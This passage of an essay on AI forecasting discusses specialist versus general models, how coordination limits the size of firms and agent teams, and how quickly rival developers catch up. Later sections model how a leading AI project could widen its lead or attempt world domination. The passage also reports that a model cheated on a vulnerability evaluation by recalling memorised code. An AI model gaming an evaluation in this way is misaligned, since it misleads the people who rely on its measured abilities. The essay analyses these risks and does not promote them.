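The half-billion-parameter model had both training for the task and worked examples in its instructions, while the large models had neither. A tuned three-billion-parameter model still scored 0.82 without worked examples, so the training matters most. The comparison doesn't test how well a large model would do with the same training.

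A less prominent result in the same study fits the idea of many separate specialists less well. On average, models tuned only on general texts scored 0.772 on general texts, and models tuned only on literary texts scored 0.789 on literary ones. Models tuned on both scored 0.753 on general texts and 0.763 on literary ones. Replacing two specialists with one mixed model would therefore lower scores by about 0.02 to 0.03, but the owner would have only one model to maintain.

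Training for a task can also teach a model a shortcut. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) asked models to pick out posts from an anxiety forum among posts from other mental health forums. A tuned model with three billion parameters scored 0.812, and a much smaller one, adapted to text on mental health, scored 0.831. Both specialists beat one general model, GPT-5.6 Luna (0.806), but lost to another, Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846).

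About 69% of the anxiety posts contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. When Huynh and Pham deleted the condition names from all the posts, the three-billion-parameter specialist lost 25.4 points and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 8.6. The specialist's original score would have misled a buyer looking for people who have not yet named their condition.

In medicine, specialized AI models have done better with images than with text. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes MedGemma, a group of models that Google made by training its general Gemma 3 models on medical data. The table compares the smallest, which has four billion parameters, with Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

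| Test (accuracy, %) | MedGemma 4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Retina images | 64.9 | 27.7 |
| Tissue samples | 69.8 | 42.7 |
| Skin images | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 64.1 | 93.9 |

MedGemma had trained on other images from the same retina and tissue collections, which helps explain its lead there. But it also led by 50.1 to 39.2 on a collection of chest X-rays that its developers had kept out of training, so training on the same collections can't fully explain its advantage. Running it cost 1/500 as much as running the most expensive model in the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, though, and a newer general model might close some of these gaps.

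The same division appears in *PsychiatryBench*, a set of psychiatric tests on which MedGemma averaged 78.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.2%. MedGemma was among the best at classifying specific disorders but scored 81.7% on planning a patient's care, compared with 96.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but it warns against concluding that medical training is useless, because the medical models also differed in size and age.

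General AI models have outscored finished specialist products for doctors in tests. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with two such products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Nature Medicine* published a version with newer models in June 2026. According to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, the best general model scored 97.4% on medical exam questions, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. The gap was wider in realistic health conversations, at 88.0% against 62.6% and 61.3%.

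In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee found "fundamental flaws" in the first version of the study. Reviewers worried that the general models had seen the answers during training (Spichak 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians judged each reply without knowing which system had written it, and the general models won again.

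Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of unlabelled answers to 620 questions in the physicians' own specialties. OpenEvidence won on accuracy 24.7 percentage points more often than it lost, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to even and GPT-5.5 lost far more often than it won. The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, which may have favoured a tool tuned for them. On questions from an outside benchmark, its accuracy lead fell to 14.1 points.

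Neither study is conclusive, and both have faced questions about conflicts of interest. Spichak reports that OpenEvidence accuses the first group of seeking access to its system for a competing product. The group stands by its work and its disclosures. Spichak also reports that OpenEvidence helped collect the data for the second study and paid the physicians.

Doctors can use both kinds of tool. Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model for a second opinion. This division of labour could keep specialist products in business for a long time. But much of their usefulness may come from their sources, references and layout, which a company could build around a rented general model.

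### Minds that can copy skills

A more basic objection is that AI systems may have no lasting need to trade. People specialize because learning is slow and nobody can copy a surgeon's skill into a lawyer's head. They then need prices and contracts to coordinate what they separately know, whereas the two halves of one brain coordinate without either. If one AI mastered contract law, its developer might copy the relevant changes into every other AI, and then no system would have a skill the others lacked. On this view, economists who expect AI systems to trade are applying a theory that depends on human limits AI systems don't share.

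Developers already copy skills this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trains a separate expert model for each of several areas, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. DeepSeek then trains a single model to imitate all the experts by correcting that model's own attempts at each task. The experts are only a stage in making the general model that customers use.

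Combining specialists into one model can work better than training a generalist from the start. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained four specialists on about 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) each, then merged them by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The merged model beat a generalist trained on the same total of 20 billion tokens, with the largest gaps on tests of individual skills such as mathematics. So even if specialized training is more efficient, people could still end up using only generalists.

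Averaging requires models with the same structure, but skills can also pass between models with different structures. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), a specialist chemistry model wrote out its reasoning on a set of questions, and another company's model was trained on the output. In five of six comparisons, the second model beat the specialist or came within two points of it.

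One reply is that systems may diverge once they can keep learning after release, an ability called continual learning. Suppose one copy of A spends a year at a shipping company and another spends it in a hospital. They could exchange notes, but a model can take in only so much text at once. They could exchange changes to their parameters, but new learning may erase old learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The company and the hospital may also forbid them to share trade secrets or patient records. If important new knowledge keeps appearing faster than any one system can absorb it, distinct systems will persist.

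How much the copies diverge depends on how much of a job is specific to one workplace. Most people become competent in a new job within a few years at most, and part of what they learn is the profession itself, which a general model would already know. The workplace-specific part might fit into a short summary. Genewein and colleagues also expect a human-level system to be able to learn continually without catastrophic forgetting. That would remove a technical obstacle to combining what the copies know, but a hospital, for example, could still keep its records private.

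The cost argument can still hold when AI systems can copy each other's skills. In the example where A needs five times B's computing power, A would have to make 20 designs an hour, twice its present rate, to match B's output per unit of computing power. Learning everything B knows might not be enough, because A would still be a larger model and so more expensive to run. Developers can reduce this expense by building models that use only some of their parameters for each request. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* cites these models as evidence that specialization works, but they are also evidence that it can happen inside a single system, without any need for trade.

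### Specialization among today's agents

Genewein and colleagues observe that specialization in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial. Developers give copies of a general model different instructions, or general agents divide the roles among themselves. These groups are often more efficient than a single agent, mainly because their members work in parallel. Ten agents that each read one document finish in about a tenth of the time one agent would need to read all ten, and identical agents do this as well as different ones.

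Human groups also benefit from differences between their members. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food. Division of labour saves resources, which can support larger groups and further specialties. AI groups might improve in the same way, but Genewein and colleagues see arguments on both sides and leave open how much specialization will matter.

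One experiment suggests that specialist AI agents can compete with a generalist in a market. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents competed in auctions for work on financial questions. After a generalist joined with all four available tools, including web search and a search of company filings, the specialists still won many of the auctions. The paper attributes this to the generalist's instructions, which had to cover every part of the job and became broad and cautious, while the specialists' instructions stayed precise.

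However, instructions are easy to copy, so one general model could fill every role in such a market, and one party could own all the specialists.

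## Coordination costs and the size of the largest project

One party could own every specialist in an economy only if it could organise them all at a tolerable cost. Large firms can often make things more cheaply than small ones, but they stop growing long before they employ everybody. Economists usually attribute this to diseconomies of scale, which are costs per unit of output that rise as an organisation grows. If AI workers bring the same rising costs, even the best AI project will leave room for others.

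### Why firms stop growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy each piece of work on the market. He answered that using the market has costs. *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) gives the example of having to rehire all your employees and rent a new office every morning. Organising work inside a firm has costs too, and Coase thought they rise as the firm grows. A firm therefore expands until doing one more task itself costs as much as buying it from somebody else.

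Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's theory, gave reasons why coordination costs rise as a firm grows. Information gets lost passing through layers of managers. If each layer passes on 90% of what matters, six layers pass on only about half. Incentives also weaken, since a salaried employee gains less from a good idea than the owner of a small business would. A large firm could try to avoid this by promising to leave its divisions alone except where central control helps, but Williamson doubted that a head office could keep that promise.

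Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could collect the knowledge needed to plan a whole economy, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) recount in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. One person knows which vehicles are travelling half empty, and another knows where there is surplus stock. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words or soon goes out of date, so Hayek wanted the people on the spot to make the decisions.

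Applied to AI, these theories predict that a project trying to do everything will eventually become less efficient than its suppliers, and will do better to buy from them than to replace them. For the forecast to hold, the size at which a project stops benefiting from growth must also be smaller than the whole economy. If that size were ten billion AI workers but the world had hardware for only five billion, one project could use all the hardware and still benefit from growing.

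### A simple model of the limit

Suppose a project has *n* workers who each produce *a*, and every pair of workers costs *c* in messages, meetings and clashes. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so net output is

*an* − *cn*(*n* − 1)/2.

Adding one worker to a project of *n* adds *a* to output but creates *n* new pairs, each of which loses *c* to coordination, so hiring raises net output only while *cn* is less than *a*. Net output peaks at *n* = *a*/*c* + 1/2. With *a* = 100 and *c* = 1, the best size is about 100 workers, who produce 10,000 and lose 4,950 of it to coordination. If better communication cuts *c* to 0.1, the best size rises to about 1,000.

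The model leaves out any advantage of size. Two separate projects with 50 workers each would have a combined net output of 7,550, compared with 5,050 for one project with 100, and workers on their own would do better still. Adding a fixed cost *F* for each project, such as the cost of training a model, gives workers a reason to combine. Net output per worker, which is closer to what competition rewards, is highest at *n* = √(2*F*/*c*). With *F* = 800 and *c* = 1, that is 40 workers, and cutting *c* to 0.1 raises it to about 126. A tenfold fall in coordination costs therefore makes the best project size only about three times as large. Quadrupling the fixed cost would double it.

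The model also assumes that every worker has to deal with every other worker. If 100 workers deal only with a central coordinator, they need 100 links instead of 4,950. Each worker then adds the same amount of coordination at any project size, and net output has no peak until the coordinator has more than it can handle.

The values of *a* and *c* may also depend on each other. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that an engineer who directs AI agents produces more but also gives every colleague more work to integrate. If *c* rises in proportion to *a*, the peak does not move. The paper predicts smaller teams, with five engineers and their agents matching 50 engineers without agents. This prediction is about teams of people, so it applies less as AI systems take over the integration.

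### Copies loyal to one person

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that AI could remove most of what limits the size of firms. Large firms already have advantages because they spread fixed costs over more sales and because some products become more useful as more people use them.

Mergers between monopolies in different industries can also raise output. Suppose one monopolist makes a chip for $20 and another builds it into a device at no further cost, and that at a price of *P* dollars people buy 100 − *P* devices. Each company adds its own markup, so the chip sells for $60, the device sells for $80, and 20 people buy one. A merged company would get the chip at its $20 cost and sell 40 devices at $60 instead of $80. Its profit would be $1,600, compared with $1,200 for the two companies together.

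Dai thinks the cost of coordinating people, which grows faster than their number, offsets these advantages today. Much of this cost comes from people wanting different things. Employees look after their own careers, so firms spend money on monitoring and auditing them. If every worker were an AI loyal to the chief executive, these costs would almost disappear. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything. The argument resembles Shulman's case for loyal groups of ems, but without requiring anyone to accept deletion. It still depends on a degree of loyalty that developers cannot yet guarantee.

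One objection is that shared loyalty doesn't give everyone the same knowledge. An employee who supports a company's plan may still not understand it, because the plan is too big and complicated to explain to everybody. Loyal copies could misunderstand a plan for the same reason. If such misunderstandings cause most of the inefficiency of large firms, loyalty will not make firms much larger.

A defender can reply that the merged firm could run its divisions as separate businesses and step in only where joint action helps, as with the price of the chip. Williamson's doubt is weaker here because a head office and divisions that share one aim have little reason to meddle or hide things from each other. The merged firm would then do about as well as the separate firms in most matters and better in a few. Its weakness would be that when a division is the only maker of something, head office has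 nothing to compare it with and may not notice that it has become inefficient.

Dai's argument also counts against a world of separately trained services like Drexler's. Services with different aims would have to check one another and bargain, while copies of a single general system could skip this. Competition might therefore push companies to replace separate services with copies of one system.

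### Fully automated firms

Patel, who developed his essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, imagines a firm in which AI systems do all the work, including management. He is only 25% sure that this picture is roughly right. In his version of Google, copies of one AI chief executive replace the 30,000 middle managers, and the AI can review every product and answer every customer. The firm can copy a trained worker, as an employer of ems can, and also a whole team that works well together. A central AI then absorbs what the copies learn. Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing for this central AI alone, because a single good decision could be worth billions.

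An automated firm could also copy itself. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people.

Patel expects much larger firms but does not think one firm must absorb the economy. Internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses now provide, and a very large company may drift from what its customers want. This is a good reason to expect a giant firm to make expensive mistakes, but a weaker reason to expect it to lose its position, because dissatisfied customers can leave only if they have another firm to go to.

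He also expects data to matter more once skilled labour is easy to copy. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or run equally good AI engineers, and still lack Tesla's self-driving software and the driving data used to build it. That would help established firms stay separate, though it would not stop one from buying another.

Patel infers from Coase that cheap internal communication will make firms bigger. But technology that helps AI copies talk to each other can also make it cheaper to find suppliers, write contracts and check deliveries. A firm's size depends on how the cost of doing work internally compares with the cost of buying it, so firms could grow or shrink when both costs fall. The historical record supports Patel, since firms have grown much larger as communication has improved over the past 500 years.

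If both costs fell nearly to zero, a firm's legal boundary would be a poor guide to who could act alone. A firm that bought almost everything from specialists could not survive without them, so the smallest unit able to survive and pursue its own plan might be a whole network of firms. Mutual dependence would not by itself put those firms under common control. Countries that rely on each other's exports still quarrel, and a supplier that can refuse to deliver keeps some power.

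### Hayek's argument with better computers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what remains of Hayek's case if AI can do all the mental work that people do. Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its branches. A manager who owns her café has good reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she keeps much of the benefit even if she falls out with the chain. If only she can acquire that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing by owning the ovens, which are useless without it, so local ownership is more efficient, as Hayek would expect.

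Now suppose AI can record what the manager knows and send it to headquarters. With two branches, central ownership is more efficient if

λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of the ordinary return she could get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, any λ above 1.6 is enough for central ownership to win. The condition is not necessary, so central ownership can also win with a lower λ.

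With *N* branches and a headquarters that can handle only *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 branches and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can handle 20 branches needs a λ of about six. If AI lets it handle all 100, the required λ falls to about 1.2. So AI favours central ownership both by making local knowledge transferable and by giving headquarters the capacity to use it.

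In the model, coordination multiplies returns by the same factor whether headquarters joins two branches or a hundred. In practice the hundredth branch may add very little, so the result supports larger firms more clearly than it supports a single firm. However, the model's case for local ownership depends on human incentives, so it would be weaker if the managers were AI systems that worked equally hard for any owner.

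Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say some decisions could stay local because AI systems do badly on rare cases with little data, some decisions can't wait for a signal to travel to headquarters and back, and no contract covers every contingency. They expect these exceptions to make up less of the economy as AI improves.

Their evidence comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies scheduled when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. The four largest American retailers have increased their combined share of the country's retail trade from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This increase fits the model, but it is far short of one company controlling everything.

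### What happens when people add agents

Experiments with teams of language-model agents partly test Dai's argument. The agents are often copies of one model that share a task and have no careers to protect, so conflicting interests should explain little of the overhead from adding more agents.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets. The table shows how the most and least successful kinds of team changed the success rate.

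| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so the best teams of agents raised the success rate in financial analysis from 35% to 63%. That work is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before it. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns, whereas a team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see. The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

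Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of reasoning turns grows faster than the team, roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. Extended to ten agents, the curve gives about 157 turns, compared with seven for one agent. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in a team of seven.

They also report that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If so, better models will make teams less useful. The threshold correctly predicted 94% of the results on software repair and command-line tasks, but the corresponding term in their statistical model was no longer significant once they allowed for having only six sets of tasks.

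Other studies find similar coordination costs. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the amount of text that agents processed grew with the square of their number, as the pairwise model implies. On logical reasoning, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B fell by 27% when the number of agents rose from one to eight. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled its groups from ten agents to twenty. Most models completed more tasks in total, but a measure of efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. Efficiency fell because agents struggled to answer requests and submit finished work in time.

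*Silo-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can coordinate well enough to match a single agent, has the results closest to Hayek's argument. Teams of two performed 15% to 49% worse than the single agent, and teams of 50 performed 80% to 100% worse on the harder tasks. The agents collected the information they needed but failed to combine it, a problem that shared loyalty would not fix.

Better organisation can reduce such losses. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), coding agents resolved conflicting changes as they arose, instead of working on separate copies and merging them at the end. As the maximum team size rose from two to four to eight, the total cost rose from $199 to $292 to $429. The score also rose, so each percentage point of the score cost $5 to $6 at every size.

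The best team size also depends on what researchers measure. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between one and 32 agents build eight web applications, and found that the text used per agent was lowest at around eight agents. Total text use rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent used the least. Text per agent doesn't measure the quality of the applications, and it can fall just because each agent has less to do.

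All these experiments test how many agents should share one task, but the size of a company depends on how many tasks it can own. If eight agents make the best team for building a website, an owner with a million agents can run 125,000 such teams and has to coordinate them only where their work overlaps. An enormous company can therefore be made up of small teams, just as a large army is made up of small squads. The experiments would be evidence of a limit on company size only if most of a company's work had to fit together as tightly as the parts of one program.

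### Costs that copying may not remove

Using loyal copies would avoid most training costs and most of the losses from conflicting interests, but the central AI would still have limited attention and have to choose what to look at. Its human owner can buy it more computing power but can't expand their own attention that way. An owner who reads 100 reports a day can follow only a tiny fraction of what 125,000 teams do, and has to trust AI systems to check the rest. Patel expects a similar problem between the AI systems that run a firm, which would know everything about it, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing. An owner who insists on understanding the business will have to keep it smaller.

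Copies also share their mistakes. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *r*, averaging the answers of *n* agents is only as good as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent answers. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand agents are about as good as five independent ones, and adding more agents can't raise that number above five. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents contribute independent evidence, and whether more of them would help. A firm made up of copies could make the same bad decision in every division at once, and rivals that used other models might survive it. The firm could protect itself by training several different models, but it would lose part of the saving from copying.

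Customers may be unwilling to deal with a company that does everything. A carmaker will hesitate to send its designs to an AI supplier that also makes cars. This could keep suppliers out of their customers' industries, as long as the customers can get equally good AI elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that people may prefer a human judge or therapist. They also expect competition law and limits on pooling data to hold back some efficient mergers.

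Legal limits constrain companies much more than governments, which can change the law. Dai expects that some countries may nationalise all their productive resources and place them under one AGI, loyal to a leader or a small group, to outcompete countries that refuse. It is less clear that the other countries would have to follow. Unlike an inefficient firm, which goes bankrupt, an inefficient country can last a long time if nobody invades it, although it will lose influence as others grow richer. Dai may also be wrong about efficiency, as were the many Western intellectuals in the twentieth century who expected Soviet planning to outperform markets. Even if Dai is right, the first result could be several centrally run national economies, which would still be multipolar.

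## How quickly rivals catch up

Even if one project can't run the whole economy efficiently, it might still dominate by having abilities that nobody else has. Forecasts of a multipolar outcome therefore depend on advances in AI spreading before the leader can turn them into lasting dominance. Researchers have measured how fast AI developers catch up with one another, but nobody has comparable data on how fast a leader could turn better AI into control over everyone else.

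### How advances spread

Robin Hanson expected information leaks to keep competitors close together. In AI, information leaks through published papers, through researchers who change employers, and through the mere news that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with little computing power can compete, gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The second example is OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several developers released similar models within months, including DeepSeek, whose R1 came out in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much computing power as OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is largely a guess.

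A developer can also train its own model on the answers of a rival's model, a method often called distillation. This takes little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But the copies are weaker than the original. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from R1 scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 62.1% on hard science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer match a broad range of abilities with several times less computing power. It may matter less for the strongest followers. According to the newsletter Interconnects, distillation explains at most a small part of the strength of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026.

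Some developers publish a model's weights (its trained parameters), so anyone with suitable computers can run it. This spreads power more durably than renting out access, because a developer can cancel a rental but can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that open models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

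Theft of a leader's model weights would have much the same effect as publication, except that only the thief would get them. The thief would have the finished model without paying to train it, but not the leader's computers or its next model. Buying chips from some of the same manufacturers also helps rivals keep pace, because a better chip can reach several of them at about the same time unless a government restricts whom the manufacturer may sell to.

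### What holds rivals back

Most of these channels work in both directions. OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers, and researchers move from small companies to large ones as well as from large to small. A channel narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders, and Epoch AI doubts that publication and staff moves help followers much more. Leading developers probably also have the best researchers. They pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

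The leading developers' larger advantage is computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower that knows how a rival built its model still has to pay for experiments and then for a training run that might take three months, while the leader keeps improving its own. If distillation made a follower four times as efficient, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink only to two and a half times. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the computing power probably can't make up the whole difference, although a big breakthrough in algorithms could allow one to.

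American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chip production is behind, but Chinese developers can smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but was much less sure about the longer run.

Developers can also close some of the channels themselves. A leader that keeps its best model private prevents rivals from training on the model's answers, but gives up the income it could have earned. Companies that now publish weights may stop. Meta's chief executive wrote an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but by 2026 the company seemed to be backing away from them, and Alibaba had shown signs of doing the same. The gap between open and closed models therefore depends partly on which companies choose to publish their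 weights, and could grow even if no company fell further behind.

### Seventeen leaders in 28 months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 leading models. They held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for as long as 100 days.

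This turnover is weaker evidence of diffusion than it looks, because Epoch AI counts models, and a company's new model often replaces its own earlier one. A later version of Epoch AI's table, which names the developers, shows that the top model changed twelve times after OpenAI released o1-mini on September 12, 2024. In seven of those cases, one OpenAI model replaced another. Google led for 16 days in the spring of 2025 and for 23 days that autumn. OpenAI held first place the rest of the time until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed it on June 9, 2026, so OpenAI led for all but 39 of 635 days.

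But OpenAI's lead was usually small. Some changes at the top fall within the index's margin of error, and Epoch AI revises old scores as it adds data. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5 in the earlier version of the scores and is 0.8 points behind in the later one. The record fits a group of close competitors with one usually in front better than it fits a lead that rotates among them or one company far ahead of the rest.

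The leading models since 2023 have all been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed them by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. If the powers in these forecasts are states, only the United States and China have developers near the front.

### How far behind open models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the highest-scoring open model and measured the time since the last date when no leading model was significantly better. This test is lenient because it counts a statistical tie as catching up. When the open model had to score strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

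The scores differed by 8 points on average. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points represent nearly seven months of progress. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, put the lag at three months, so open models were not catching up by this measure.

Later figures are similar. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, a level that closed models had passed 19 weeks earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

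Cyberattack skills matter more for dominance than most of what these indexes measure, because an AI that can break into computers may be able to steal from rivals or disable them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, and AISI gives this test less weight than the short tasks.

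The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the biggest gains in cyber ability that AISI had ever observed. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat those gains. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

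Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests the model produced working attacks on a part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On that benchmark, an open model nearly caught up with the April jump in about four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in October on an index of many cyber benchmarks. The broader index is a better guide to overall skill, but an attacker may need only one method that works.

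Models can score higher on such tests by recalling code from their training. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in public code. Recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the problem makes all the scores less reliable but doesn't necessarily favour open models.

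General ability can also spread faster than cyber ability. In May 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks ten weeks later. But The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was far behind those models at cyberattacks when AISI and CAISI tested it together, and raises distillation as a possible explanation. Distillation could explain the gap if closed models refuse to write attacks, because rivals would then have no such answers to copy.

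### From months to a gap in power

The size of a leader's advantage depends on how fast ability is growing as well as on the follower's lag in months. If ability doubles every *D* months and a follower is *L* months behind on the same path, the leader's ability is 2 to the power *L*/*D* times the follower's. With a four-month lag, that is 2 times if ability doubles every four months and 16 times if it doubles every month.

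| Ability doubles every | One-month lag | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | 128 |

If the doubling time fell from four months to one, followers would have to cut their lag to one month to keep the gap at a factor of 2. That would be difficult if a training run took three months, because the run alone would put them behind by a factor of 8. Faster research might shorten the runs too, but a constant lag keeps the gap from growing only if progress doesn't speed up.

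The calculation requires a kind of ability that can double, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish. Epoch AI's index doesn't give a ratio of power, because a score of 160 doesn't represent twice as much ability as a score of 80.

These lags also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two can differ widely. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, 2026, Anthropic's best model on the index was 5.8 points lower, or about five months behind at the average rate of progress. Anthropic passed GPT-5.5 Pro 47 days later. A follower that is short of chips could instead need a year to make up a five-month lag.

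Even a large gap in ability isn't enough to predict who would win a conflict, because the number of copies each side can run also matters. If the leader's model does twice as much useful work per hour but the follower can run three times as many copies, the follower gets more done. At present, computing power mostly adds to the leaders' advantage. A follower with half the ability and a tenth of the computers would get only a twentieth as much done.

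The effect of a lag also depends on how long it takes to attack and to build a defence. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a follower that is four months behind and needs three months to build a defence loses to an attack that takes six months but survives one that takes eight. Nobody knows how long either would take in a real attempt at world domination, which would also have to deal with armies, nuclear weapons, power stations and any alliances the other powers formed.

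A power whose AI is months behind may still be able to do the leader serious damage, which could discourage the leader from trying to take over. AISI describes the lag as a period when defenders who have the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. But repairs take time to reach users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped.

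### What could widen the gap

AI that does AI research could increase the leader's advantage even if every company kept its present share of computing power. The leading companies can use more copies of better models for their own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

Suppose the follower stays exactly four months behind the leader on the same path, and research speeds up sharply once models reach a certain level. The leader reaches that level first, and its ability starts to double every month instead of every four. When the follower gets there four months later, the leader has gone from twice the follower's ability to 16 times. The follower then speeds up too, and the ratio stays at 16. The lag is four months throughout, so anyone who measured only the lag would miss the growing gap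 in ability.

If the leader rented out its research models, followers could speed up at almost the same time as the leader. But the leader might keep the models for itself, as Carl Shulman expected a leading emulation project to do.

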